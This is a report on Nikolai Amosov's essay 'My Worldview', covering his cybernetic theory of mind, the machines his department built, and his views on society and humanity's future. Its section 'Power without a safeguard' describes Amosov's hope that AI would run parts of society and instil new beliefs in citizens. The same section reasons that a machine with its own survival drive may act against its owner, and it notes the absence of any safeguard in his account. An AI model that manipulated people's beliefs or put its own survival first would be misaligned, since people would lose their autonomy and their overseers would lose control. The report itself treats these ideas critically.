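# Nikolai Amosov's essay "My Worldview" on mind, society and artificial intelligence

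## Who Amosov was and how the essay came to be written

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon in Kyiv. For about thirty years from 1959, he also headed a department of biological cybernetics, a field that treats organisms and their brains as control systems. He wrote popular books with printings in the millions and sat in the Soviet parliament, first under Khrushchev and Brezhnev and again under Gorbachev. His essay "My Worldview" ("Moyo mirovozzrenie") brings together his philosophical ideas, from the structure of matter to the prospects of humanity. He wrote it in 1992 and kept revising it. This report follows a late version, which Amosov (2002) published as "Main Ideas of My Worldview" in *Энциклопедия Амосова. Алгоритм здоровья* (Amosov's Encyclopedia: The Algorithm of Health).

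### Surgery and engineering

Amosov qualified as a mechanic and ran shifts at a power station in Arkhangelsk. He then took a medical degree there in 1939 and an engineering degree by correspondence in 1940. His engineering diploma project was a design for a large steam-turbine aeroplane. He had hoped to do research in physiology, but according to the autobiography at the front of the *Encyclopedia*, the only postgraduate place was in surgery.

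Amosov spent the Second World War as leading surgeon of a horse-drawn field hospital with 200 beds and five doctors. A little over 40,000 wounded passed through it. According to the Amosov Institute's museum guide, *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова*, he operated on more than 5,000 of them himself. After the war he made his name in Bryansk by removing diseased parts of lungs, an operation he had never seen and had to work out alone. He moved to Kyiv in 1952 and began simple heart operations in 1955.

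In 1957, at a surgical congress in Mexico, Amosov watched an operation with a heart-lung machine, which pumps and oxygenates the blood while the surgeon works on the heart. He could not buy one, so he designed his own and had a factory build it. His team tried it on dogs and then, at the end of 1958, on a patient whose heart had stopped during an ordinary operation, but the patient died. After another year of experiments, they operated successfully on a boy with tetralogy of Fallot, a severe inborn heart defect. In the 1960s his laboratory also produced an artificial heart valve with a covering that kept blood clots from forming. The American surgeon Albert Starr arrived at a similar idea at nearly the same time.

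His clinic became a separate institute of cardiovascular surgery in 1983, and he directed it until the end of 1988. Amosov estimated that the clinic and the institute together had operated on more than 80,000 heart patients. He gave up surgery in 1992, after one of his patients died of an infection, and wrote "My Worldview" that same year.

### Cybernetics, models and complex systems

The heart-lung machine also led him into cybernetics. In 1958 he set up a laboratory to practise operations with the machine, and it soon took on engineers and mathematicians to study the physiology of the heart. Kyiv's Institute of Cybernetics, under the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, made the laboratory one of its departments.

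Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which a controller measures the state of something, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and measures again. A thermostat controls room temperature this way, and a healthy body automatically regulates blood pressure, blood sugar and many other quantities through hormones and nerves.

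An open-heart operation suspends part of this. While the machine moves the blood, the surgical team has to keep the patient's circulation and oxygen supply within bounds and judge from a handful of readings what the whole organism will do next. To make that judgement, the team needs a model. Amosov used the word for a simplified copy of an object, in a brain, on paper or in a computer, that can be used to predict or steer the object's behaviour. In the essay he defined a model as distorted as well as simplified, so he never expected one to be complete. He most wanted "working" models, which take a starting state and compute the states that follow. A doctor can try out a treatment on a working model of the circulation, but not on a textbook chapter about it, though the chapter is also a model.

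By the late 1960s, Amosov had extended his thinking about control from the patient to the brain and society. Society was a longer step than the brain, which does much of the controlling in a patient. In society, the controller is a government, which uses means such as pay, punishment and persuasion and gets back work, along with approval or protest. In *Моделирование сложных систем* (Modelling Complex Systems), a booklet for the general reader, Amosov (1968) dealt with a single class of complex systems "of the living type" that runs from the cell to society. He described knowing as a kind of modelling and proposed that computer models could improve control in medicine, psychology and economics.

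Amosov names five lines of research that took shape in the department's first decade: the body's regulating systems, from blood chemistry up to the cerebral cortex; the mechanisms of the mind and artificial intelligence; psychology and models of personality; sociology and models of society; and the global problems of humanity. The essay later takes up its subjects in almost the same order. He traced the ideas to notebooks on thinking and the body's regulating systems that he had filled in Cherepovets around 1940. The group produced about twenty dissertations and five monographs before it broke up in the 1990s, when only the artificial intelligence researchers stayed.

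The comparison is harder to apply to a state than to a patient. A surgeon knows roughly what blood pressure a patient needs, but nobody has a figure like that for a society, whose members have their own aims and may change their behaviour once they learn what the model predicts. Late in life, Amosov made a more basic complaint. In the concluding chapter of the *Encyclopedia*, he writes that science has only primitive descriptions of living things and not a single working model, so people manage bodies and states by trial and error. This was a harsh verdict, given that his own department had been building computer models of hearts, minds and societies since the 1960s. Apart from the researchers the department had trained, he thought, cybernetics had served only to satisfy his curiosity. He had even modelled himself, as an "I" that receives stimuli, feels, acts and collects its reward, and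 he reports that the models were no help in living.

### The popular author and the deputy

Amosov was used to writing for people outside his profession. In the autumn of 1962, after a girl died on the operating table, he wrote an account of the day that became the opening of *Thoughts and Heart* (*Mysli i serdtse*). The book went through more than thirty editions and appeared in most European languages. Akademperiodyka (2013), the publishing house of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences, reprinted the whole text in a memorial volume. *Reflections on Health* (*Razdumya o zdorovye*), which grew out of a public lecture, reached about seven million copies, counting printings in mass magazines. From the late 1960s he lectured all over the Soviet Union on subjects from exercise to socialism and artificial intelligence. He hoped his seat in parliament would protect him from the KGB, the security police,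 when he spoke at the edge of what the authorities allowed.

He held his seat in the Supreme Soviet from 1962 to 1979 without joining the Communist Party. The sessions took a few days a year, and deputies voted unanimously. His main work as a deputy was holding weekly meetings with people who needed help, mostly with housing.

In 1988, as censorship loosened, *Literaturnaya gazeta*, a national weekly for the educated public, printed a statement of Amosov's views on human beings, society and socialism, which he called his manifesto. The essay later took up similar subjects. In 1989, doctors at his institute nominated him for the Congress of People's Deputies, the new Soviet parliament created by Gorbachev's reforms. He won in the first round against five rivals, including the Communist Party's candidate. The Congress then chose him for the smaller Supreme Soviet, which sat continuously. After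 three months there, he decided that the debates were empty talk. He left that autumn on medical grounds but remained a member of the Congress.

Amosov's election had a lasting effect on his philosophy. As a deputy he could see restricted statistics and banned books, and he used newspapers to run three large surveys of public opinion. He still used figures on human motives from one of these surveys, run in June 1990, in the 2002 text of the essay. He also gave up his belief in socialism during these years, and when he summed up his ideas in 1992, he did so partly to replace it.

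### Versions of the essay

Amosov states in his autobiography that he wrote "My Worldview" as an article in 1992, that several publications printed it, and that he had been expanding and improving it ever since. The essay is often dated to around 2000, which fits the later revisions rather than the original. In the same book's bibliography, he lists it under *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy), the leading Russian journal in the field, no. 6 for 1992. This supports the recollection that the essay appeared in that issue.

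| Year | Text | Place of publication | Relation to the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | "My Worldview" | *Voprosy filosofii*, no. 6 | Earliest version in Amosov's bibliography |
| 1994 | *Mind, Human Being, Society, Future* | Kyiv | Book on the same group of subjects |
| 1998 | *My Worldview* | Donetsk | Book with the essay's title |
| 1998 | *Voices of the Times* | Kyiv and Moscow | Memoir |
| 2002 | "Main Ideas of My Worldview" | Chapter of the *Encyclopedia*, Moscow and Donetsk | Version followed here |
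| 2003 | "Cogitations about Eternal Problems" | Visnyk of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences, no. 12 | Unknown |
| 2003 | "A Few Fundamental Questions" | The same journal | Unknown |

The 2002 chapter is short, about 20,000 characters in Russian, or some ten book pages. Amosov wrote for general readers. In the preface he asks them to treat the whole volume as popular science, and at the start of the chapter he apologises that extreme brevity has made the ideas less scientific. The *Encyclopedia* is mostly a collection of his earlier popular books and articles, which he edited, cut and supplemented. He promised to annotate his old views rather than delete them.

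Amosov seems to have written parts of the chapter at different times. He writes that he has studied his questions with models for the past three decades, which suggests a date of about 1990 if he was counting from the founding of the department. A few pages later, he says that people have been discussing the threats to humanity for a quarter of a century. If he was counting from *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources listed in his bibliography, he wrote that sentence around 1997. He also describes the Internet as now moving into first place among society's sources of information, which suggests that he wrote this passage after 1992. This evidence isn't proof, but it fits his account of continuing to add to the text.

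A friend's recollections suggest that the wording was fairly stable. Trakhtenberg (2011), a Kyiv physician who often talked with Amosov in his study, quotes a work called "My Worldview" on the scales along which ideologies differ. The same eight scales appear in the 2002 chapter, in the same order and nearly the same words. Trakhtenberg also lists the chapter titles of one of Amosov's books, which he does not name. The last is "Main Ideas of My Worldview", and the sentences he quotes from the book's ending also close the 2002 chapter. The chapter may therefore have begun as the summary at the end of a longer book. Trakhtenberg quotes in Ukrainian but does not say whether he used a published translation or made his own.

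Amosov wrote his memoir *Voices of the Times* in 1998, when heart disease had left him barely able to walk, and it came out for his eighty-fifth birthday that December. The *Encyclopedia* followed in 2002, the year of his death. He still did not regard the worldview as finished. In the afterword he says that he had not worked out the connection between organisation and self-organisation and meant to go on thinking about it.

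A year after Amosov died, the Academy's journal, the Visnyk, published two articles under his name. *Cogitations about eternal problems* (Amosov, 2003) appeared in the December issue, next to *Відданість справі* (Devotion to the Cause) (Torzhevska, 2003), a tribute for the ninetieth anniversary of his birth. The other article was *Кілька принципових питань* (A Few Fundamental Questions) (Amosov, 2003). The journal's records contain no summary of either article by Amosov, so it is unclear whether one of them reprints or condenses the essay. The first title recalls the end of his autobiography, where he lists the "eternal questions" of philosophy as truth, the mind, the human being, society and the future of humanity. The essay covers the same five subjects, but so does nearly everything he wrote on philosophy in his last decade, so the title is only weak evidence that the article is drawn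 from the essay.

Everything attributed to the essay from here on therefore comes from the 2002 chapter, not from the 1992 article, the 1998 book or the posthumous pieces. The chapter shows what Amosov was willing to print in 2002, but not whether he already held those views in 1992.

### The order of the argument

Amosov opens with the claim he considers most important, that human biology sets a "corridor of variants" for how people behave and how societies develop. He then turns to matter, which he describes as structures and the connections between them. Unstable particles combine into larger structures without any plan. He calls this self-organisation and derives biological evolution from it. The first models, DNA and RNA, appear with living cells, and he defines mind as control that works through models. He applies this definition to the cell, the brain and society, then discusses consciousness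 and artificial intelligence. He also digresses briefly on telepathy and levitation, which he has never seen but hesitates to rule out.

He then discusses what people need, how strongly each need drives them and how far upbringing can change it. Next he describes societies, with their collective mind and ideologies, and presents the results he obtained by modelling socialist and capitalist countries, rich and poor. He ends with a forecast for the next fifty or sixty years, concluding that humanity will not perish but that saving it will take stubborn work.

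## What the essay says about the mind and about thinking machines

The 2002 chapter covers the mind and artificial intelligence in about two pages. The *Encyclopedia* also contains a much longer text titled "My Worldview", probably a revision of the 1998 book, which the chapter condenses. In the chapter, Amosov only names the steps by which a mind works, and he explains them in the longer text.

### Control through models

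Amosov defines mind (*razum*) as an apparatus that controls objects by acting on models of them, guided by criteria of what is best. In the chapter, he adds that these criteria express the goals of whoever has the mind, and for living things he lists survival, reproduction and improvement. The definition doesn't require a brain, and in his view even a cell has a simple mind in its genome. He wanted it this broad, and in the long text he quotes a definition by V. A. Zvegintsev that ties mind to living organisms and complains that it leaves no room for artificial intelligence.

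The long text also distinguishes a mind that is a tool from a mind that is a person. The tool is an improved regulator that works for an owner who sets its task, and Amosov prefers to call it *intellekt*. A mind that is a person works for itself. It has programs for survival and self-assertion, and a centre, the "I", that keeps track of where it is and of its relations with others. Both kinds fit his definition of *razum*, but he sometimes uses the word only for the person.

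In a brain, a model is a group of neurons joined by links. Acting on a model means raising its activity, which spreads along the links to other models and weakens as it overcomes the links' resistance. Frequent firing makes neurons easier to excite, and links that carry many signals conduct better, so a mind changes itself by thinking. Inhibition keeps the excitement from spreading to the whole brain at once.

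### One decision from start to finish

Amosov thought that the mind works in portions, which he called Functional Acts. He illustrates one with a man who meets a dog.

The man notices an animal out of the corner of his eye and looks at it properly. His eyes turn the light into nerve impulses, and their pattern in the cortex forms a temporary model of the animal. His mind compares this with models in long-term memory and picks the closest match, a big and probably vicious dog, though the match may be wrong. He uses the stored model's links to other models to forecast what the dog might do. It is running towards him, but is still far away and could turn aside. He decides it is coming for him.

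The models of the dog are linked to the brain's centres of need, which respond with fear and a first wish to run away. The man could instead try to frighten the dog by shouting, but he judges that he has the strength to run, picks a place to hide, and works out the route, the speed and the effort. So far he has tried out his actions only on models. Once he decides, the activity of the chosen plan rises until it can drive his muscles. He runs, looking back at the dog and ahead at the road, and corrects his movements when the results differ from the plan. When the dog stops, the man wonders whether he ran for nothing, and remembers the episode for next time.

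Amosov writes that the mind controls objects, but feelings control the mind. In his account, people rank their options by the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feeling. For each need, he draws a curve that relates what a person gets from the world, the "payment", to how good or bad it feels. The feelings from all the needs add up to a "level of mental comfort", and people choose the act they expect to raise it most. A feeling's weight is reduced by one coefficient if it concerns a future event, and by another if it concerns something imagined rather than perceived.

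Better information takes time and effort, so a person also has to know when to stop thinking. Amosov describes a quick first estimate. If it is clearly favourable, the person acts and settles the details along the way. If it is clearly bad, the person drops the idea. If it is neither, the person assesses the situation again, examining the object more closely and comparing more plans. How much uncertainty someone accepts before acting is a character trait, their appetite for risk. Most Functional Acts stop before any movement, and Amosov thought these unfinished acts make up most of our spontaneous thinking.

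### Attention, consciousness and will

Many such acts run at the same time, and Amosov proposed that a "system of amplification and inhibition" chooses between them. At each moment it finds the most active model, strengthens it and damps all the others. The strengthened model is the conscious thought. The others keep interacting in the subconscious, where the next thought forms. After a moment the strengthened model weakens and another takes its place.

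In the programs from Amosov's department, a single centre could check every model in turn. He admits that he cannot imagine such a centre in a brain with millions of models. He suggests instead that strongly excited neurons inhibit their neighbours until only one group remains active. This is a sensible solution, though he offers no measurements to support it.

Attention becomes consciousness when the system also keeps track of the self. Animals and small children follow only their surroundings, while adults also follow their own bodies, feelings and actions, and have a word for "I". At a third level, people watch and direct their own thoughts and can put themselves in someone else's mind. Amosov doubted that most people had fully reached this level. People use will when other feelings get in the way of an act they have chosen. The words "I must" then add activity to the act and help carry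 it through. Amosov thought these words drew on what the physiologist Ivan Pavlov called the goal reflex, an inborn drive to finish what one has started.

Amosov calls the scheme a hypothesis and says that nobody has isolated the groups of neurons it depends on. His main evidence is that machines built on it behaved roughly as he expected. This supports the scheme as a design for a machine but is little evidence that brains work the same way. He argues even less for his account of consciousness, which he defines by what it does, selecting thoughts and locating the self. Anyone who thinks consciousness is a matter of inner experience will say he has assumed the point in dispute.

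### The same ideas in 1968

Much of this was already in Amosov's 1968 booklet *Modelling Complex Systems*. He described information there as knowledge of a system expressed in a model, and his definition of a model was close to the essay's. He also distinguished the two kinds of memory that he still used in 2002. Short-term memory is the temporary activity of some elements, and long-term memory is the structure of the links between elements.

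The booklet explains recognition with a small network on three floors. Four receptors on the ground floor respond to an object. Two of them excite one model on the second floor, and the other two excite another. These two models together excite a single model on the third floor, which stands for the whole picture. Other models recognise sequences in time, much as a reader recognises a word from the order of its letters. In living systems the match is only probable, and some information is lost on each floor, so nobody can rebuild the original picture exactly from the top model.

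One picture can excite several models at once. Amosov wrote that to act sensibly, the system must pick one model and suppress the rest, which requires a special system. He later used such a mechanism to explain consciousness.

Amosov also argued that one could, in principle, keep a complex system's program and replace the physical processes that carry it out. His case for machine minds depends on this claim. He saw life as a set of programs that run mostly on proteins, but he could conceive of technical systems that move, grow, respond and adapt. The late text rests on the same assumption. By then he had adopted the language of self-organisation from the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the physicist Hermann Haken, although he had already written in 1968 that living systems arose gradually from chance encounters between simpler ones.

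### What the department built

Amosov dates his general algorithm of mind to the early 1960s. Soon afterwards a group that included Alexander and Lora Kasatkin turned it into a program for the BESM-6, a large Soviet computer. As Amosov recalls in the long text, the program simulated a network of 200 models and 2,000 links. Its "intellect" travelled through a drawn maze towards a target, avoiding dangers, getting past obstacles, looking for food and resting. The group had given it needs and feelings, a conscious thought, a subconscious and some ability to learn.

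The group also could not make the program's network much larger, because the computer had to recalculate the activity of every model one after another and each step took five minutes. An American edition of Amosov's 1965 book on modelling thought and the psyche came out in 1967, and he presented the algorithm and the model at a conference in Washington.

Amosov's team needed activity to move along many links at once, so in 1973 they built a network in hardware, with simple electronic units representing images, movements and feelings. The network steered a cart called TAIR around the institute's garden. TAIR had motors, wheels and sensors, including a scanner that measured distances. Amosov took it as further proof that a machine could in principle reproduce his algorithm. The team spent more than ten years on this approach but never managed to build a large network.

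In 1983 Ernst Kussul, a member of the same group, proposed a neurocomputer, a machine built to run a network of artificial neurons. The work continued for several years, with Japanese participation. The network had 8,000 elements and links, learned from examples and could read texts in different handwritings. Amosov thought it worked well, but only at recognising images, which he considered the first stage of the mind. He thought a developed mind was still very far off.

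These results support a narrower claim than the one he wanted to make. The maze program combined many of his functions in a tiny world, and the neurocomputer performed one of them well on realistic material, but none of the machines combined many functions on realistic material.

### What he expected of artificial intelligence

Amosov changes his mind as he writes the long text, and remarks that the reader may have noticed his enthusiasm fading. He lists fourteen features of the human mind that a machine would need, including fantasy, a large memory, competing criteria and the three levels of consciousness. He says programmers could reproduce any one of them, but that combining them all is hopeless for the time being, and he rules out a universal machine mind for the foreseeable future. The brain's 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand or more links, impress him most.

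Then Amosov learned that the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had gone online and was answering thousands of queries. He pictured the parallel search through its thirty volumes, and his mood improved. He now thought people could reproduce a large part of the list with an effort like the one that decoded the human genome. He is even more confident in the chapter. He writes that a human-level machine is very far off but possible, and that it "undoubtedly will be", though not as a copy of the brain's structure. He says the speed of electronics can make up for the brain's complexity. He gives no calculation to support this, and online search is weak evidence for a mind, so his certainty is largely unsupported.

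Amosov had given up hope of creating a powerful artificial mind by copying biology. Building one from artificial neurons would require tiny trainable processors and something like a brain stem, with simple reflexes and centres of need already in place. People could then teach it and bring it up like a child. He called this fantasy. He expected neural networks to recognise images, and ordinary digital programs to handle abstract ideas and several lines of thought at once. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that run on digital computers and handle abstract language as well as images.

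Amosov was more practical about medicine. He did not expect anyone to entrust a patient's treatment to a machine soon, because the body has so many feedbacks and collecting the information was hard to automate. Instead, he proposed an advisory machine that would store tables linking signs to diagnoses and diagnoses to prognoses. It would suggest a few likely illnesses from the patient's complaints and recommend tests to choose between them. The extent of the examination would depend on how dangerous the illness was; a cold, for example, would not require examining every organ. The operator could stop the program and add conditions. He thought such a machine could weigh more information than a doctor, without the doctor's subjectivity.

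Amosov thought machines could surpass people, at first on limited tasks with clear criteria. He still preferred a living mind for running a complex, changing system in real time, and he expected the most from people and machines working together.

Machines could have feelings in Amosov's sense of the word, because he defines a feeling as a measure of how well the world meets a need. The maze program already had some. Machines could also have goals. The designer sets the first ones, but Amosov lists a class of needs that a mind creates for itself, and he thinks a machine that was a person would require a drive to survive. He does not ask whether such a machine would experience anything. He does not estimate when a human-level machine will be built, though he thinks computer immortality might take one or two centuries.

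### From models to a machine mind

Amosov defines a mind as something that controls things through models, which are patterns of elements and links. Different materials can carry the same pattern, so a machine can have a mind. This follows almost immediately because the definition is so broad. A chess program (not Amosov's example) meets it by having a model of the board, trying out moves on it and ranking them.

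Amosov's claim that a machine could have a mind like ours is harder to defend. It requires that a builder can work at the level of groups of neurons and ignore whatever goes on beneath them. His own rules for modelling show why this is uncertain, because the right level depends on the problem. In an earlier chapter of the *Encyclopedia*, he explains that a model of cancer is useless without the cell's genetic machinery, while a model for heart defects can start from whole organs. Nobody had shown which of these cases thinking resembles.

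A physics review, *The robot and the human. Where's their similarity limit?* (2018), addresses the same weak point. It contrasts a robot's computer "brain" with a human brain that processes information at every level, from the quantum to the social, and stresses that humans set their own goals. The argument about goals is the weaker of the two, because people do not choose their first needs either. They get them from their genes, much as Amosov's machine would get its needs from its designer.

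The objection about levels is more serious, and Amosov had partly conceded it. In the long text he writes that every neuron in the cortex is itself a mind, and that nobody has built one. He replies that engineers need not copy nature, because they can invent something different that works better. Speed alone would not be enough, since a fast machine can still lack a process that matters. But he also judged minds by how hard a problem they can solve and whether they can create. By that standard, the lower levels matter only if machines without them keep failing at something, so the objection weakens with each task that machines master.

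### Power without a safeguard

Amosov expected machines to advance from monitors and advisers to controllers. In the chapter, he predicts that artificial intelligence will supplement governments and may take over many functions of a society's mind. It would provide for citizens' needs and instil new beliefs in them to soften their natural egoism. He offers this as a hope. He does not describe a machine escaping human control, or propose a safeguard against one, in either the chapter or the long text's discussion of artificial intelligence. The operator can interrupt the medical adviser, but the purpose is to improve the advice.

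Amosov's own distinction between tools and persons leads to the problem. A machine that works for an owner does what the owner asks, within the limits of its models, but one that works for itself and has a drive to survive may want something else. Amosov thought civilisations beyond the Earth, without people, would need this second kind. But he called the consequences for human civilisation quite unclear, and wondered whether eugenics combined with artificial intelligence was tempting or frightening. In the earlier chapter on modelling, which is not part of the essay, he asked what would happen when a very powerful artificial intelligence took part in government, but he left the question open and turned to the design of computer models.

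## What the essay says about human nature, society and the future

In the essay, Amosov describes human beings as herd animals that acquired a longer memory and a gift for invention. They created language, religion, science and art, but their basic needs stayed much the same and still limit how they behave. He bases his views on property, government and the future on this claim. He thought upbringing could only partly soften people's egoism, so he hoped machines would help.

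### Inborn needs and the reach of upbringing

Most of Amosov's figures come from a questionnaire that *Literaturnaya gazeta* printed in June 1990. More than 5,000 readers replied, and he treated 500 of them as experts, among them psychologists, doctors, sociologists, philosophers and teachers. According to Amosov, the experts ranked needs by how strongly they drive people's actions, with fear first, followed by hunger, sex, property, company, leadership, interest, freedom and play. They estimated that strong and weak people differ by a ratio of three to one in character, which he equates with capacity for work and leadership. They also thought that education, religion and ideology could change inborn needs by 25 per cent. Amosov adds that egoism is 20 times stronger than altruism. He also counts love, faith, authority, justice and truth among the inborn needs, so he does not regard morality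 as purely a product of upbringing.

These numbers are opinions about human nature from people who chose to answer a newspaper survey. Amosov had also used two of them before the survey. In an article he wrote in mid-1988, he put the differences between people at about three to one and said his models assumed upbringing could change people by 25 to 40 per cent, though nobody knew the real figure. The experts may have reached the same numbers independently, or his questions may have steered them. He concedes in the essay that one should not overrate the questionnaires, the models or the experts.

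Amosov was inconsistent about upbringing. In the *Encyclopedia*'s chapter on society, he allows a further 30 per cent for beliefs that an ideology drills into people, but also writes that needs change by only 20 to 30 per cent and that people slip back when the rewards change. Near the end of the book he gives a range of 20 to 40 per cent, which he thinks would in theory be enough to bring humanity into balance with nature. A great deal therefore depends on this number, but it is hard to say what it measures. Anyone can reduce the coefficient for a need in a computer model by a quarter, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a person to be a quarter less greedy.

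Amosov modeled a person as a system of four equations relating how much the person works, what society pays for the work, how tiring it is, and how the pay and the tiredness feel. Solving them gives the amount of work the person will do, what they will earn, and how happy or miserable they will be. A fuller version includes more needs, hopes and disappointments, and also predicts how often the person will speak for or against the government. In his models of whole countries, a simplified version of this person represents each social group.

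### From the pack to private property

Amosov looked for the origins of society in ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and drew especially on Konrad Lorenz and V. R. Dolnik. He believed that the ancestors of humans lived in packs with a code of conduct, under which members competed for rank but did not kill one another, protected the young, and united against outsiders. He regarded this code as the source of human morality. He acknowledged exceptions in the chapter on society, where he wrote that pack members sometimes kill each other and mentioned infanticide among the behaviour Lorenz described.

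Amosov found dominance and submission everywhere, even among bacteria, and concluded that hierarchy cannot be eliminated and that equality of rank and reward is impossible. He still wanted equal civil rights, and for Ukraine he tentatively suggested that the highest personal incomes should be eight or nine times the lowest.

Amosov based his argument about property on models that represented a state as a point on three axes. The first axis ran from public to private ownership and also measured economic inequality. The second ran from totalitarian rule to democracy with competing parties. The third was economic output per head, which turned out to matter most, because wealth brings education and changes the order of people's needs. He then modelled rich, middle-income and poor countries moving from socialism towards capitalism, and calculated how stable they would be and how fast they would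 grow.

Amosov argues that private property has prevailed over socialism. He calls it "biological" because it uses the greed and ambition of strong people to make them work and look after what they produce. He adds that the state still needs about 30 per cent of income to help the weak. Under socialism, he writes, people lose the habit of effort, and citizens consume only 30 to 40 per cent of what the economy produces, compared with 60 to 70 per cent under capitalism. But he thinks capitalism does little for a country with low morals, illiterate citizens, too many children and no capital.

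The essay gives few of the models' figures. Amosov says there is no point in quoting them, since the events of recent years have made everything plain. He also says the results were what one would expect from human nature, but they could hardly have differed, because he had built his view of human nature into the equations. The models show what follows if greed and ambition work as he thought. The Soviet Union's economic record is better evidence against socialism, though it provides little evidence about biology.

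Even if Amosov was right about human drives, they are not enough to justify his politics. Greed may explain why people work harder for themselves, but whether a society should rely on it depends on what the society is for. Amosov names four tests of a good ideology: the happiness of the people, stability, progress and, more recently, the preservation of nature. By his own account, these tests conflict. Strong people are happier under capitalism, while weak people are better off under socialism, which pays them little but reliably and does not demand much work. Someone who cared most about the weak could accept everything he says about biology and still choose socialism. Amosov chose capitalism because he gave more weight to growth and thought the poor would eventually gain from it.

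The essay does not respond to any published critic on this point, but Amosov limits his claim elsewhere in the book. He writes that he would not risk deriving humanity's future directly from its genes, and that we can only learn from biology what people will not do. The rich, for instance, will not treat the needs of poor countries as equal to their own. He also reports that ethologists have found animal precedents for democracy, anarchism, socialism, oligarchy and despotism, sometimes within a single species, and concludes that nature does not determine a fixed political order. This position is easier to defend, but it weakens the case for calling private property "biological", since he counts collectivism among the inborn needs too. To know what people will never do, he would also have to know how far upbringing can change them, and he was less sure of that figure than of any other.

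### Government, ideology and religion

Amosov thought the best form of government depends on a country's wealth, ranging from limited democracy, or even dictatorship, in very poor countries to competing parties in rich ones. He reasoned that people need education and a degree of comfort before they can look far ahead and compromise. He admired what South Korea's generals achieved, who in his words gave people no rights but governed effectively.

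His own cybernetics gives a reason to doubt this. A controller needs feedback, but in a totalitarian state, as he describes it, one ruler steers society by his own feelings and ideas. In 1988 he had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, as saying that such a state destroys the people who bring it unwelcome signals. A poor country needs to learn of its mistakes as much as a rich one does, and the essay does not explain how a dictator would hear about them.

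An ideology, for Amosov, is a set of choices between needs that pull in opposite directions. He lists eight scales:

- freedom or equality;
- material or spiritual goods;
- work or entertainment;
- the common good or one's own;
- tolerance or intransigence;
- the present or the future;
- God or matter, which he also calls faith or knowledge;
- values shared by all humanity or those of a nation, religion or class.

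Whoever creates an ideology picks a point on each scale, puts these choices into words and spreads them. Amosov calls ideas the genes of society. He thinks they become as real as things once enough brains and books contain them, because they then direct what masses of people do. They spread only if they appeal to an existing need. He explains socialism, for example, by people's similar bodily needs, and capitalism by their differences in strength and ability.

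Amosov carries this reasoning too far with religion. He infers that good is stronger than evil in human nature because the idea of a good God has spread more widely and lasted longer than any other. But religions have also spread through conquest, schooling and state support. Elsewhere in the book he gives another explanation, tracing faith to the feelings of young animals for their parents and the leader of the pack. People who want a powerful authority to protect them need not be good. The inference is also hard to reconcile with his claim that egoism is 20 times stronger than altruism.

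Amosov remained a materialist. In the afterword he considers standing in church with a candle and decides it is not for him. But he thought belief in God restrained people, and he expected governments to keep supporting religion for that reason. He called God and the soul fictions but preferred them to other fictions, since in his view every ideology consists of words that people have come to believe.

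### The next fifty or sixty years

Amosov based his forecast on United Nations statistics on rich and poor countries, extending the trends and adjusting them for what he thought people would and would not do. He expected the world's population to reach 10 billion. Births would fall below deaths by the middle or end of the century. Production would triple, energy use would rise by about half, and the burden on the environment would double or triple. Consumption per head would double in rich countries and grow almost sixfold in poor ones, but the poor would still consume only a fifth as much as the rich.

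Amosov worried most about hunger. He thought the planet could feed 10 billion people, but no better than it fed its population at the time, and that about 100 million people in the poorest countries would go hungry and live on charity. A longer forecast in the *Encyclopedia* treats 46 very poor countries, mostly in Africa, separately because world averages would hide their situation. Amosov estimated that these countries would be short of 100 million tonnes of grain a year, which would cost about 15 billion dollars. He also expected AIDS to get much worse in poor countries, and thought poverty could drive some nations to terrorism or war. He predicted relapses into what he called "social madness".

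Amosov's main reason for hope was education, which was rising even in the poorest countries. Educated people have fewer children and produce more. This is the strongest part of the forecast because it rests on a statistical trend and does not depend on a theory of human nature.

The essay is weakest on climate. Amosov doubts that the atmosphere will overheat, and in the longer forecast he argues that a 40 per cent rise in energy use could not warm it significantly. But warming comes mainly from carbon dioxide, which builds up in the air and traps heat from the sun, so the source of the energy matters more than the amount. His argument would be reasonable if the warming came from the heat that engines and power stations give off. He had figures for the growth of carbon dioxide emissions in poor countries but did not use them here.

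Amosov expected science to bring great changes, but slowly. He listed biotechnology, genetic engineering, alternative energy, artificial intelligence and the ability to control the mind. He thought large populations and the mass of old equipment would delay their spread, but that a breakthrough by the end of the forecast period might change our idea of human beings and society. In the longer term, he thought artificial selection would have to supplement natural selection, through genetic tests and early abortion, and that courts might one day order electrodes and drugs for persistent criminals. He recognized that strictly controlling people for the sake of survival conflicts with personal freedom, but offered no way to reconcile the two.

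Amosov was confident that humanity would survive, but he was confident about little else. In the essay he predicts no golden age and places his hopes in a collective mind of humanity, which he saw forming at the United Nations, so far "with a low level of consciousness". Near the end of the book, he says he is about half confident that countries will mature and solve the problem by themselves. He also writes that hundreds of millions of people may have to die before people learn to economise and the rich learn compassion. These remarks are much darker than the essay's statement that humanity will not perish, but they do not contradict it.

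### What he published under Soviet rule

Amosov's 1968 booklet proposed economic models that Soviet planners could have used without changing ownership. He went further the next year with a pamphlet on modelling social systems. It had a print run of 100 copies, and the authorities soon withdrew it. His department could not open an official project on society, so he worked on the subject alone.

Kichanova, Grigoryan and colleagues also included a piece by Amosov, "Meditation and the Heart", in *Humanism Atheism*, a book of Soviet propaganda for foreign readers. Their introduction describes it as a documentary story about life and death, goodness and justice. It is very probably translated from his book *Thoughts and Heart*, because the titles nearly match, the volume took its text from the magazine *Science and Life*, and Amosov recalled that the magazine had reprinted the opening of *Thoughts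 and Heart*.

In the volume's first article, Inga Kichanova argues that people can do good without God and increasingly prefer good works without faith to faith without good works. The older Amosov would have agreed that people can do good without God, but he doubted that most would manage it. The volume is poor evidence that he had ever thought otherwise, because it was the editors who chose a surgeon's story to support the case for atheism. By 1988 he could publish his disagreement with official atheism, and he wrote that calling religion the opium of the people had never been historically accurate and that religion had always supported morality.

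That remark comes from the statement of his views that *Literaturnaya gazeta* printed after refusing it for a long time. The statement is the best text to compare with the essay, because Amosov reprinted it in the *Encyclopedia* with comments.

| Subject | Article of 1988 | Essay and other late texts of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | People are egoists first, but upbringing can strengthen altruism | The same |
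| Property | The need for it is inborn, but public ownership is morally better | Private ownership works better and suits human nature |
| Hired labour in private firms | Immoral, but allowed under strict laws | Normal employment, with unions to protect workers |
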